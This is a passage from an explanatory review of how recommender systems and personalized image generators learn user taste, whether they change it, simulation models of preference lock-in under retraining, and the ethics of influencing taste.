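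Choices between two images also don't show how much a user likes either one. In the formula that Bai and colleagues use, only the difference in appeal affects the prediction, so adding 5 points to the appeal of every image, or subtracting 5, leaves the prediction unchanged. A user who loves both images and a user who dislikes both can give the same answers. If someone grows tired of everything a generator makes, her choices may not change until she stops using it.

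Suppose a woman used to pick watercolors and has now stopped. The table compares three possible reasons.

| Reason | Why she picked them before | If watercolors return after a few months | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is bored of them | She liked them | She picks them again | Pause them and keep the old choices |
| Her taste has changed | She liked them | She still avoids them | Give the old choices less weight |
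| She never liked them | The alternatives were worse | She picks them only against something worse | Stop treating the old choices as signs of liking |

Her clicks so far could be the same in all three cases. Waiting to see what she picks later takes months, and she may not come back often enough to tell the cases apart. Asking her is quicker. A generator could offer one button for "not today" and another for "not any more", although someone who is sick of watercolors may well press the second and regret it a few months later.

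## What evidence is there that algorithms change people's taste?

A system that learns a person's taste also decides much of what that person sees or hears, so it could change the taste it is learning. It could reshape that taste by moving it in a new direction, or entrench it by serving more of the same until it strengthens or stops changing.

Suppose a streaming service starts putting jazz at the top of a woman's home screen, and jazz goes from 5% of her plays to 20%. She may have come to like jazz, or she may just play whatever is at the top. If the service stops putting jazz there and she goes back to 5%, her taste has probably not changed much. The evidence for a change in taste would be better if, a month later, she picked more jazz from a list that gives every genre an equal place, and similar listeners whose home screens never promoted jazz did not.

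| What researchers measure | What could explain a change besides taste |
|---|---|
| Consumption: what people play while the system recommends things | The system offered them different things |
| Stated liking: how people rate a work right after the system recommends it | They took the recommendation as a hint, or the effect will soon fade |
| Later free choice: what people pick from a neutral set after a delay | Not much, if a comparison group did not change in the same way |

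The delay matters because some preferences formed through laboratory exposure disappear within a week. The comparison group matters especially for entrenchment. A man who plays the same kind of rock for five years may be stuck because of his recommendations, or he may just like that kind of rock. To show entrenchment, researchers would have to find that the tastes of similar people without the recommendations changed more.

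### Rating a program after seeing a prediction

Recommenders often show users a guess at how much they will like something. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) used three laboratory experiments to test whether false guesses change people's own ratings. In two of them, people rated television programs immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the system's. This effect is known as anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen.

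The effect was linear, so a prediction twice as far off moved people's ratings about twice as far. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they took the prediction as information about the program and weren't just echoing a number.

The experiments measured stated liking, which the predictions could have changed in two ways. People may enjoy a program more when they expect it to be good, or they may have only a vague sense of how much they like it and use the prediction to choose a number. A follow-up study partly supports the second explanation. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that the bias was smaller when the system showed its prediction as a graphic instead of a number, although no design removed it. Part of the bias came from the prediction using a scale that matched the one on which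 people answered. This suggests that some of the effect lies in how people turn their liking into a rating, and the liking itself may not have changed.

This is a problem for a taste profile even if nobody's taste changes. If an image generator labels a picture "95% match" and then asks for a rating, the user's rating will partly reflect the generator's prediction.

### Podcasts on the home screen

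In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analyzed an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For a randomly chosen group, a program picked the podcasts to suit each person's music listening. The others got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

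Personalized suggestions raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by about 29%. They also made each person's listening less varied and more different from other people's. These results measure consumption rather than taste, and they are roughly what one would expect from showing people different podcasts.

The experiment also affected what people streamed from other parts of the app, where both groups had the same options. That looks more like a change in taste, but it could also be a delayed effect of the same suggestion, because someone who discovers a series through a suggestion will probably open the next episode from their library.

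After the experiment ended, the effects "quickly dissipated", and on average people went back to the listening habits they would otherwise have had. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing later free choice, and it is evidence against a change in taste. But the test was weak because the row of suggestions disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so many people saw very little of it. Years of personalized suggestions could have a more lasting effect.

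Other field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether recommendations narrow what people consume. Holtz and colleagues report that personalization made individuals' choices less varied in one experiment, even in parts of the website that weren't personalized, but left variety unchanged or slightly increased it in another. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) calls the evidence that recommenders reinforce existing preferences "mixed and inconclusive".

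Even if a change in consumption lasts, taste may not be the cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign still affected users' engagement after it ended. The researchers think the recommender learned from users' responses to the campaign and adjusted what it served them. The share of celebrity content in recommendations rose by a relative 1.1% to 1.7% for users who had been getting a moderate amount of it, but hardly changed for those who already got a lot. Because the recommendations had changed, users' later viewing can't show whether they had come to like anything new.

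### Do recommendations narrow people's listening?

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compared the songs that more than 100 million users searched for or played from their own collections with the songs that algorithmic playlists or radio stations chose for them. Like Mok and colleagues, the researchers measured variety by how spread out each person's songs were.

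Anderson and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of users, the songs they chose themselves were more varied than the ones the algorithm chose. Users whose listening became more varied over a year also shifted away from algorithmic playlists. But people may turn to an algorithmic radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want something else. The researchers acknowledge that their consumption data can't show whether using the algorithm makes listening less varied or wanting less variety leads people to use it.

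In their data, scores for the variety of a person's listening in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with scores for the next month and at 0.56 with those a year later. Dividing 0.56 by 0.72 to correct for noise gives a true stability of about 0.78. Most people who listened widely one year still did the next, although the correlation would not detect a narrowing that affected everybody equally.

### Six weeks with an unfamiliar genre

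In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), 251 people completed a six-week experiment. They each picked a genre they were curious about and, in each of four sessions, saved a playlist from that genre to their Spotify account. In the later sessions, they could use a slider to choose between songs typical of the genre and songs closer to what they already liked.

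By the last session, participants' most-played songs on Spotify were slightly closer to the chosen genre in energy, mood, danceability and use of acoustic instruments. The average distance fell by about 0.03, where most distances were between 0 and 1.

The study had no group without the tool, and people who are curious about classical music might have played more of it anyway. However, Liang and Willemsen randomly gave some participants a first playlist of songs typical of the genre and others a more personalized one. Those who started with typical songs moved further towards the genre. Curiosity can't easily explain this difference, because random assignment should have made it about equal in both groups.

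However, the researchers asked people to listen to these playlists, and the assigned songs could count among their most played. People who used Spotify every day changed less than those who used it a few times a week, as one would expect if the assigned songs were a smaller share of their listening. The result is therefore still about what people listened to. Checking the same accounts some months after the playlists stopped would have been more informative.

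### Pictures from a machine

Experiments on AI-made art have mostly measured how people judge it, and have seldom tested how it affects their taste. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed each of 316 American adults one of three Midjourney pictures. About half read that an AI had made the picture, and the rest read that it was by Mika J. Baker, an artist the researchers had invented.

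On a seven-point scale, people's appreciation of a picture averaged 4.32 when they thought an AI had made it and 4.93 when they thought a person had. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen rating from the second group would be higher than one from the first about 63 times in 100. People who saw a picture labeled as AI-made did not differ significantly in their views of AI or of careers in art from another 154 people who saw no picture.

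The experiment measured how much people said they liked one picture after seeing it once. Nobody saw other pictures or came back a week later, so it can't show whether AI art changes what people like.

There is better evidence that AI can change people's judgments in other areas. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot had people judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and showed them the answers of an AI that was biased towards one of the two. Over time, the answers people gave before seeing the AI's became biased in the same direction. But they were learning to misjudge something that had a correct answer, which liking doesn't, and a person who starts to see more sadness in faces doesn't necessarily come to like sad pictures.

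*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' later opinions on the topic they were writing about. It also cites studies which found that AI changed the tone and vocabulary of people's texts, and that people who created things with AI produced more similar work. Wei and colleagues use these findings to support the assumption, in their mathematical model of lock-in, that users' preferences move towards whatever a generative model produces.

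The findings only partly support that assumption. A change in someone's opinion about a political question doesn't show a change in their taste in prose. And people's texts may become more alike because accepting a suggested sentence is quicker than writing one, even if the writer finds it a bit bland. To show a change in taste, researchers could ask people to choose between unsigned texts by strangers, some in the assistant's style. If those who had used the assistant for a month picked that style more often than those who hadn't, their taste as readers would probably have changed.

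### Believing that a person made it

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what people believe about unlabeled pictures. They used a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people, mostly reached through a popular blog, judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. An AI had made 26 of them, and the median participant got 60% right. At the end, participants named their favorite picture.

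People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favorite. This is after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone else. The gap was almost the same for AI-made favorites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so it doesn't come from people recognizing good human art.

People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Both explanations are possible because participants named a favorite only after making all their guesses. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote the poem. This fits the second explanation slightly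 better, although readers could easily have begun to suspect who wrote a poem while reading it.

Even people who dislike AI art often chose some as their favorite:

| Opinion of AI art | Favorite was AI-made | Of those AI-made favorites, share believed to be human-made | Favorite was AI-made and believed to be human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
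| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

A low opinion of AI art therefore does little to protect people from its influence, at least when the pictures are unlabeled. The numbers may differ elsewhere, because the readers of one blog are an unusual group and the organizer had removed AI pictures with obvious defects. The test also measured stated liking only once, so it shows that people can like AI pictures without knowing that AI made them, but not whether their taste has changed.

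The way researchers measure preferences also affects whether they detect a preference for human art. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, found this preference when 102 people chose between two works, but not reliably when 250 people rated works on a scale. Ratings could also miss a small change in taste.

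### Could a label cancel the effect of familiarity?

If people like a picture less when they know an AI made it, a label might also change how they respond to seeing such pictures repeatedly. In Malecki and colleagues' experiment, the label lowered appreciation by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, seeing an item nine times raised liking by 0.58 points, also on a seven-point scale. The materials were very different, but a label could plausibly reduce liking for a picture by about as much as seeing it many times increases it.

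The label might only lower initial liking, which would still rise with repetition. Or it might prevent that rise, since repetition does very little for things people dislike. It might even make liking fall through evaluative conditioning, if a viewer who dislikes AI keeps seeing a style together with a label she finds unpleasant. The starting points in the invented numbers below are close to the averages in Malecki and colleagues' experiment.

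| Times seen | No AI label | Label only lowers liking | Label blocks the rise | Label reverses the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Experiments that show each picture once can provide data only for the first row, where the three kinds of label effect look the same. Blocking seems less likely for the average viewer, because 4.3 is still slightly above the middle of the scale. It is more likely for people who strongly dislike AI art.

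A label can also reduce existing liking. According to Chen and colleagues, people who first rated an image without knowing who made it rated it lower after learning that it was AI-made. A person might spend months getting used to a style in unlabeled pictures, then like it less when a platform starts labeling them as AI-made. It is unclear whether they would like the style itself less or only those pictures.

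AI labels probably protect people who pay for a personalized generator less than they protect someone who comes across AI art while scrolling. Paying users know that an AI makes the pictures and evidently don't mind much, and they may feel that the pictures are partly their own because they wrote the prompts.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

None of these experiments gave people a personalized generator for several weeks and then tested their taste on works from elsewhere. The closest in design is *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022), which studied music recommendations with 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For four weeks, participants received a three-minute mix of unfamiliar electronic tracks every weekday. One group's mixes covered 20 genres, while the other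 group got only trance. The researchers tested participants again a month after the mixes ended.

Participants said whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music every month, every two weeks, every week, twice a week or every day. Each "yes" counted as one point. Scores rose slightly by the end of the four weeks of listening, but a month later they were no longer reliably higher than at the start. The two groups did not differ. The median starting score was already 4 out of 5, so many people's scores had little room to rise.

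After the study, participants rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.7 out of 5 and recalled that it had been 3.1 beforehand. But by then they knew what the study was about, and people who have spent weeks on something may like to think it changed them.

The mixes did make people curious. Those who heard 20 genres opened the full playlists more often than those who heard only trance, even though they seemed to like the music slightly less. They also learned about the genre, since far fewer of them still thought electronic music rarely uses acoustic instruments.

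These results cover only how open participants said they were and what they did during the experiment, and there was no control group that heard no mixes. Porcaro and colleagues also logged participants' Spotify listening, which could have shown their later choices, but technical problems left them with records from only 66 people.

The mixes also differed from what a personalized generator would make, because everyone in a group heard the same ones and the music was deliberately unfamiliar. A personalized generator starts from what its user already likes, so it may be more likely to reinforce the user's taste than to change it. To detect that, researchers would have to test whether users become less open to everything the generator doesn't make.

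## What happens when a model and its user's taste shape each other?

Most research on how a generator and its user's taste change each other uses mathematical models. These represent users with a few simple equations, and the simulated users' tastes change only in the ways the researchers chose. The simulations can therefore show what would happen if taste changed in a certain way, but not whether people's taste does change that way.

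### A fixed step towards each item

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned the mere exposure effect into a formula. A preference vector describes the user's taste, and a list of the same length describes each item. To get the user's rating, the program multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and adds some noise. After each exposure, the taste changes like this:

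new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

γ is the fraction of the gap that one exposure closes. Suppose a user's taste is (0.6, 0.4), where the first number stands for watercolors and the second for woodcuts. She sees a watercolor, which is (1, 0). If γ is 0.1, her taste moves to (0.64, 0.36), and after seven watercolors in a row it is about (0.81, 0.19).

The long-run effect depends on how the recommender picks items. Curmei and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 random items and a γ of 0.1.

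| Selection rule | What the recommender shows | What happens to the user's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any item, with equal probability | It hovers around the average of all items |
| Greedy | The item with the highest predicted rating | It converges on one item that keeps coming back |
| Softmax | Mostly items with high predicted ratings, sometimes others | It keeps wandering through the range of items |

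Softmax has a setting that controls how strongly it favors high ratings. When the setting is low, the user's taste changes quickly but stays close to the middle. Raising it slows the change and makes the taste more pronounced.

The recommender had to estimate the user's taste from ratings, but the patterns were much the same when it knew the taste exactly. Under the greedy rule, the estimate still affects the user's final taste, because the recommender starts from a random guess and may settle on an item that wasn't the user's original favorite. The same rule could therefore reinforce one user's taste and change another's.

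Unlike the mere exposure effect, the formula can make a user like an item less after seeing it. If her taste is (2, 0) and she sees an item at (1, 0), her taste moves down to (1.9, 0), so she likes the item slightly less. This downward shift keeps preferences from growing forever, but psychologists haven't observed it.

Curmei and colleagues also modeled hedonic adaptation, in which people's happiness returns to its usual level after a change. In each round, taste moves a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline, whatever the recommender shows. On its own, this pull eventually erases any effect of the recommendations, but when combined with the effect of exposure, it leaves taste somewhere between the baseline and the recommended items.

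Suppose each exposure moves a user's taste 10% of the way to the item, and the pull moves it 1% of the way back to her baseline each round. A user with a baseline of (0.6, 0.4) who sees only watercolors would end up at about (0.96, 0.04) instead of (1, 0). Once the watercolors stopped, half of the change would fade in about 69 rounds. If the two rates were equal, she would get halfway from her baseline to (1, 0). Nobody has measured either rate in people who use a generator, though the podcast listeners soon went back to their old habits, which suggests the pull can be strong.

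### High scores from steering the user

Services often judge a recommender by engagement and diversity. Curmei and colleagues measured engagement by the average rating and diversity by how evenly a user's consumption was spread across the items. If taste never changes, softmax gives the best trade-off between the two.

They then built a "persistent" recommender, which compares its latest two estimates of the user's taste and shows only items that lie in the direction of the change. If the user's taste has moved a little towards woodcuts, the recommender shows her more items in that direction, which moves her taste further. In the simulation, this moved users' tastes in a circle through the range of items.

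The persistent recommender did worse than softmax for users with fixed tastes, but it scored higher on both engagement and diversity for users whose taste moved 10% of the way towards each item. A listener might hear only jazz in January, only folk in February and only techno in March, and like each of them at the time. Her ratings would be high and her record for the year would look varied, even though she heard only one genre each month.

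Curmei and colleagues consider this kind of steering arguably undesirable, and it doesn't show up in either score. A service that tested many recommenders and kept the one with the best scores could unintentionally end up with something similar. But the simulation used items described by only two numbers, and real people may be harder to lead in a circle.

### Interest that grows without limit

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses a different rule, which in its simplest form raises a user's interest in an item by a small amount after a click and lowers it by the same amount if they see the item and don't click. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, so if an item keeps appearing, interest in it eventually rises or falls without limit. In simulations with five recommenders, all but the one that picked at random soon narrowed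 the user's interests to a handful of items.

Curmei and colleagues rightly object that unlimited interest in one kind of content isn't plausible, but this matters less than it seems. In the simulation, the chance of a click is already 99.9% when interest reaches 7, so more interest can hardly raise it. Jiang and colleagues also note that their results can be extended to interest with upper and lower limits. It is less plausible that a user would end up clicking on the same few things every time, and the greedy rule in Curmei and colleagues' own simulation produces much the same result.

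Curmei and colleagues make a stronger objection to the model in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021). In that model, they say, the system's estimate of a user's preferences directly changes the real preferences. But a wrong estimate can't change anyone's taste until it affects what that person sees.

Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so the recommender can limit how often it shows each one. A generator makes new items all the time, but this helps only if interest in one picture doesn't carry over to others in the same style.

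### Training a generator on what users pick

A recommender's catalog stays the same when a user's taste changes, but a generator's output can change too if the company retrains it on the pictures users pick. Wei and colleagues modeled these changes in taste and output as a three-step cycle.

The generator makes several candidates, and the user picks one. Each candidate has a reward, which measures how well its features match the user's preference vector. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to e^(τ × reward), where τ is the sharpness of the choice. The higher τ is, the more reliably the user picks the best match. Bai and colleagues used this formula, with two candidates and a τ of 1, to fit taste profiles.

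**The retraining.** The company trains the next version on a mixture of picked outputs and reference data:

new share of a style = (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its share of the picks

η is the fraction of the training data that comes from the picks. If the user chooses among very many candidates, a style's share of the picks is its old share of the output multiplied by e^(τ × reward) and divided by the average of e^(τ × reward) over all the output.

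**The change in taste.** The user's preference then moves towards the average features of the new output:

new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average features of the output

β is the adaptation rate. This is close to Curmei and colleagues' exposure formula, except that the user moves towards the generator's whole range of output rather than one item at a time.

### Two styles over ten rounds

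Suppose a generator makes 60% watercolors, with features (1, 0), and 40% woodcuts, with features (0, 1). The user's preference is (0.6, 0.4), τ is 1, β is 0.2 and there are many candidates. The reward is then 0.6 for a watercolor and 0.4 for a woodcut.

Watercolors get a weight of 0.6 × e^0.6 = 1.093 and woodcuts 0.4 × e^0.4 = 0.597, so watercolors make up 1.093 / 1.690 = 0.647 of the picks. With no reference data, that is also their share of the new output. The user's preference for watercolors becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.647 = 0.609.

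If half of the training data instead comes from a reference set with equal numbers of watercolors and woodcuts, the new share is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.647 = 0.573. The table continues both calculations.

| Round | Watercolor share, picks only | Preference for watercolors | Watercolor share, half reference data | Preference for watercolors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
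| 1 | 0.647 | 0.609 | 0.573 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.551 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.799 | 0.680 | 0.545 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.881 | 0.525 | 0.542 |

Without reference data, a mild preference for watercolors turns into a generator that makes almost nothing else. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in.

Most of the lock-in would happen even if the user's taste never changed. With her preference fixed at (0.6, 0.4), watercolors would still reach 92% by the tenth round, because each version of the generator trains on her picks from a version that already favored watercolors. Her changing taste speeds this up. If she chose between only two candidates at a time, the lock-in would be slower, and watercolors would have a 62.4% share after the first round instead of 64.7%.

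Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any item can be the end state, where the generator makes only that item and the user's preference matches it. They prove lock-in only for starting points that are already lopsided. With these two styles, the proof requires watercolors to make up more than 87.5% of the output and the preference to be within 0.25 of (1, 0). The example starts at 60:40 and meets both conditions only from the ninth round, so the arithmetic, rather than the proof, shows that it reaches them.

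Lock-in also depends on what the features measure. If two items have identical features, the user picks both at the same rate and neither displaces the other. A generator whose features record only the medium could lock in on watercolors but still paint harbors, cats and portraits.

### How much reference data is enough?

With enough reference data, Wei and colleagues prove that the generator and the user's preference always reach the same outcome, wherever they started. The exact condition is

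η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

L_p limits how much a change in the generator's output can alter the next round's picks, and L_w does the same for a change in the user's preference. They are worst-case limits:

L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

At a τ of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the sum is about 357. The proof therefore covers only training data with less than 0.28% user-picked output. If the user's preference never changed, the condition would involve only L_p and the limit would be 0.72%. A company that kept user picks to such a small share of its training data would learn very little from its users.

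The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the two-style example settles down with 50% picks. The equations give an exact limit for this example. Suppose the share of watercolors and the preference for them are both slightly above one half, by an amount d. Selection raises the lead among the picks to about d × (1 + τ/2), and mixing in an even reference set multiplies it by η. The lead shrinks if

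η × (1 + τ/2) < 1

At a τ of 1, this allows up to two thirds of the training data to come from picks. Above that, whichever style starts ahead stays ahead. If picks made up 80% of the data, that style would settle at about 81% of the output. The two-thirds limit applies only to two equally represented styles with separate features, but it shows how far the general proof is from what a particular system might need.

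A single outcome prevents entrenchment, but it also erases differences between users, which is a drawback for a personalized model. In the example with half reference data, the user starts with a preference for watercolors and slowly loses it. A user who started with a preference for woodcuts would lose that too, and both would end up with no preference and the same pictures, because the reference data reshapes both users' tastes to match the reference set. If tastes also returned to a personal baseline, as in Curmei and colleagues' model, some of the difference between the two users would survive.

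### Experiments with real generators and simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions by retraining real image and text generators, but they simulated all the preferences. A program used the choice rule to select outputs, relying on a separate classifier to identify what each output showed.

In the main experiment, an image generator made 10,000 pictures per round from ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. The program picked 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on those pictures, either alone or mixed with real photographs. They set τ to 5 and β to 0.01.

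| Generator | Simulated user's starting preference | Share of that category, trained on picks only |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching image generator | Airplanes | Over 95% after 20 rounds, from about 10% |
| Diffusion image generator | Airplanes | 58% to 59% after 10 rounds, in three runs |
| GPT-2, writing news | Sports | Over 90% after 10 rounds |

When the simulated user started with a preference for cats, the image generators moved towards cats instead, so the starting preference determined which category took over.

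The generators changed much more slowly than the formula predicts. With a τ of 5 and a pure preference for airplanes, airplanes should go from 10% to about 94% in one round. With a τ of 1, they should pass 90% after about five rounds, but in the experiment the categories stayed close to balanced. Brief extra training probably teaches a generator only part of each shift. Picking half of the candidates may also limit how selective the program can be.

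When 90% of the training data was real photographs, the categories stayed nearly even whether the simulated user preferred airplanes or cats. Wei and colleagues take this as consistent with their proof of a single outcome. But at a τ of 5, the proof applies only when picked images make up less than one in ten billion of the training images, so it doesn't cover this experiment, where they made up 10%.

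The share of photographs in the training data explains much of the result. Even if every picked image showed an airplane, airplanes would make up only 19% of the training data, with 9% coming from the photographs and 10% from the picks. With equal parts photographs and picks, airplanes could reach at most 55%, and in the experiment they leveled off at around 50%. So the selection was still heavily one-sided, and the photographs only limited its effect.

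The experiments also hardly tested whether taste and output change together. With a β of 0.01, a preference keeps 82% of its starting value after 20 rounds, so the two simulated users still had very different tastes when the experiment ended. With a β of 0.3, the preference for airplanes weakened at first because the generator was still making other kinds of images. It recovered as airplanes became more common, and lock-in came later.

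### Choosing what to preserve

Reference data costs money, so Wei and colleagues also designed a program to find the cheapest set that keeps chosen categories above a minimum share of the output. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output, and gave these categories the highest collection costs.

| Reference set | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four |
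|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed set met the target for about a third less than the larger even set. It left out all the birds, cats, deer and dogs to do this, because the program had not been set to protect them. A company using this method would need to know in advance which styles its users might miss.

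With GPT-2, the design produced output that was 14% world news, just short of the 15% the researchers wanted, even with 90% reference data. GPT-2 doesn't reproduce the mixture it trains on very accurately, and its output was uneven even without any picks.

### What boredom would change

Neither the exposure formula nor Wei and colleagues' model includes satiation. Some studies that Curmei and colleagues cite for hedonic adaptation measured something like it. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks. In another, three 15-second looks at a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points. But in the formula, taste returns to the baseline regardless of what the user sees, so someone whose baseline is to love a painting would never tire of it.

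In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, Warlop, Lazaric and Mary looked for signs of boredom in ratings from the film website MovieLens. They measured how many of a person's last ten ratings were for the same genre, giving more weight to the most recent ones. Ratings for comedies, action films and thrillers fell as people had recently rated more of them, while ratings for dramas rose at first and then fell. A straight line explained none of the variation in average drama ratings, but a curve with one bend explained 77%.

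This looks like an inverted U for a whole genre, which matters more for a generator than boredom with one film. But the dates show when people entered their ratings, not when they watched the films. People may also rate their favorite thrillers first, which would make later ratings lower even if they weren't bored.

If boredom works this way, even a greedy recommender may not get stuck on one item. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) modeled options whose appeal falls with each consecutive exposure and recovers during a break. They proved that if all the options lose and regain appeal in the same way, always showing the most appealing one is the best policy. The recommender then switches whenever another option becomes more appealing. By contrast, the same greedy rule keeps the user on one item in Curmei and colleagues' simulation.

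Adding boredom to the two-style example shows how an inverted U could stop lock-in. Suppose the numbers are the same as before, with no reference data, except that each percentage point of watercolors above 70% of the output reduces the reward for watercolors by 0.05. If the user's preference keeps pace with the share of watercolors, their appeal rises until they reach 70% and then falls.

| Round | Watercolor share without boredom | Watercolor share with boredom |
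|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.850 | 0.768 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.798 |
| Long run | 1.000 | 0.833 |

In the long run, the user's preference for watercolors is 0.833, but boredom lowers it by 0.667. The remaining 0.167 equals her preference for woodcuts, so she no longer favors either. Weaker boredom might not be enough to maintain this balance. If each percentage point lowered her preference by only 0.03, watercolors would still take over completely.

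A user can also get bored of a style after the generator has nearly stopped producing anything else. Suppose she tires of watercolors when they make up 99% of the output and woodcuts make up the rest. If the generator shows her two pictures at a time, only about 2% of the pairs would include a woodcut. In the other pairs she would have to pick a watercolor, and the company would train on that pick as if she had wanted it. If the generator had stopped making woodcuts entirely, retraining on its own output could not bring them back. Reference data would help because it keeps the alternatives available.

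Users' boredom would also have less effect on a model that is retrained infrequently. In Ex2Vec's formula, a listener can recover from boredom within days, but a company may retrain a large generator only every few months. By then, the training data would mix users' picks from weeks when they were bored and weeks when they were keen.

### One person's profile and everyone's generator

Wei and colleagues use a single preference vector for all users. Their model fits a generator that a company keeps retraining on everyone's picks, or a private one that a person keeps retraining on her own. It doesn't fit a system like Bai and colleagues' image generator, where only the taste profile changes. There, a user who picks watercolors for a year gets more watercolors, but the generator can still make woodcuts just as well. Resetting her profile would bring the woodcuts back, but it wouldn't undo any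 change in her taste.

When many people share a generator, one person's picks barely affect the output, but the output may still affect her taste. Wei and colleagues sketch an extension with several groups of users, and we can use their equations to see what might happen to a minority. Suppose 60% of users start with the preference (1, 0), for watercolors only, and 40% with (0, 1), for woodcuts only. The generator starts with equal shares of the two styles and trains only on picks, with the same τ and β as before.

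| Round | Watercolor share of output | Woodcut fans' preference for watercolors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

By the seventh round, the woodcut fans slightly prefer watercolors. This result assumes that everyone sees the same mixture and that their tastes move towards it at the same rate, however little they like it. The second assumption is doubtful, because in Mrkva and Van Boven's experiment, repetition increased people's liking very little for words they disliked.

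Personal profiles could protect the minority who like woodcuts by showing them mostly woodcuts. But if the company keeps retraining the shared generator on pooled picks that are mostly watercolors, the generator may get worse at making woodcuts. Woodcut fans would then get worse woodcuts even with a personal profile.

Generators can also affect one another, because pictures that people pick and post online may end up in the training data of other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies several models that train on each other's output, and reports that this can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of users' picks. In a reversal, a company's generator could move towards watercolors while its users kept choosing woodcuts.

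## When is it wrong to change someone's taste, and what can limit it?

Reference data can stop a generator from settling on one style, but in the two-style example it also gradually weakened the user's preference. People who build personalized generators may therefore affect users' tastes with or without reference data, and they have to decide which changes are acceptable.

Changing someone's taste isn't wrong in itself. Teachers, friends and critics do it routinely, and people are often grateful. Leaving a taste alone is also a choice. Parents who stop offering a vegetable after a few refusals help decide what their child will like, and a generator that makes only what a user already picks never shows her other things she might have grown to enjoy.

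### Tests for acceptable influence

Changing someone's taste without their consent isn't always wrong. A father who plays Ella Fitzgerald in the car does nothing wrong if his daughter becomes a jazz fan, even though he never asked her. Consent also doesn't always prevent harm. A man might ask a generator to teach him to love minimalist pictures, and then find that he can no longer stand the cluttered folk art he and his wife collected, a loss he never agreed to.

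A change in taste can produce its own approval, so asking people afterwards whether they are glad isn't enough, even though it would clear the father. Suppose a company finds that glossy fantasy portraits are the cheapest pictures to make well, and steers its users towards them. A year later the users love the portraits, find everything else dull and thank the company, but their thanks are only evidence that the steering worked.

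Influence that people don't notice is not necessarily wrong, though *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) discusses the view that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. The babies who learned to like a vegetable purée had no idea what their mothers were doing, and that was fine. Noticing an influence also doesn't give people much control over it. An office worker who hears the same radio station eight hours a day may know exactly why she is starting to like its songs.

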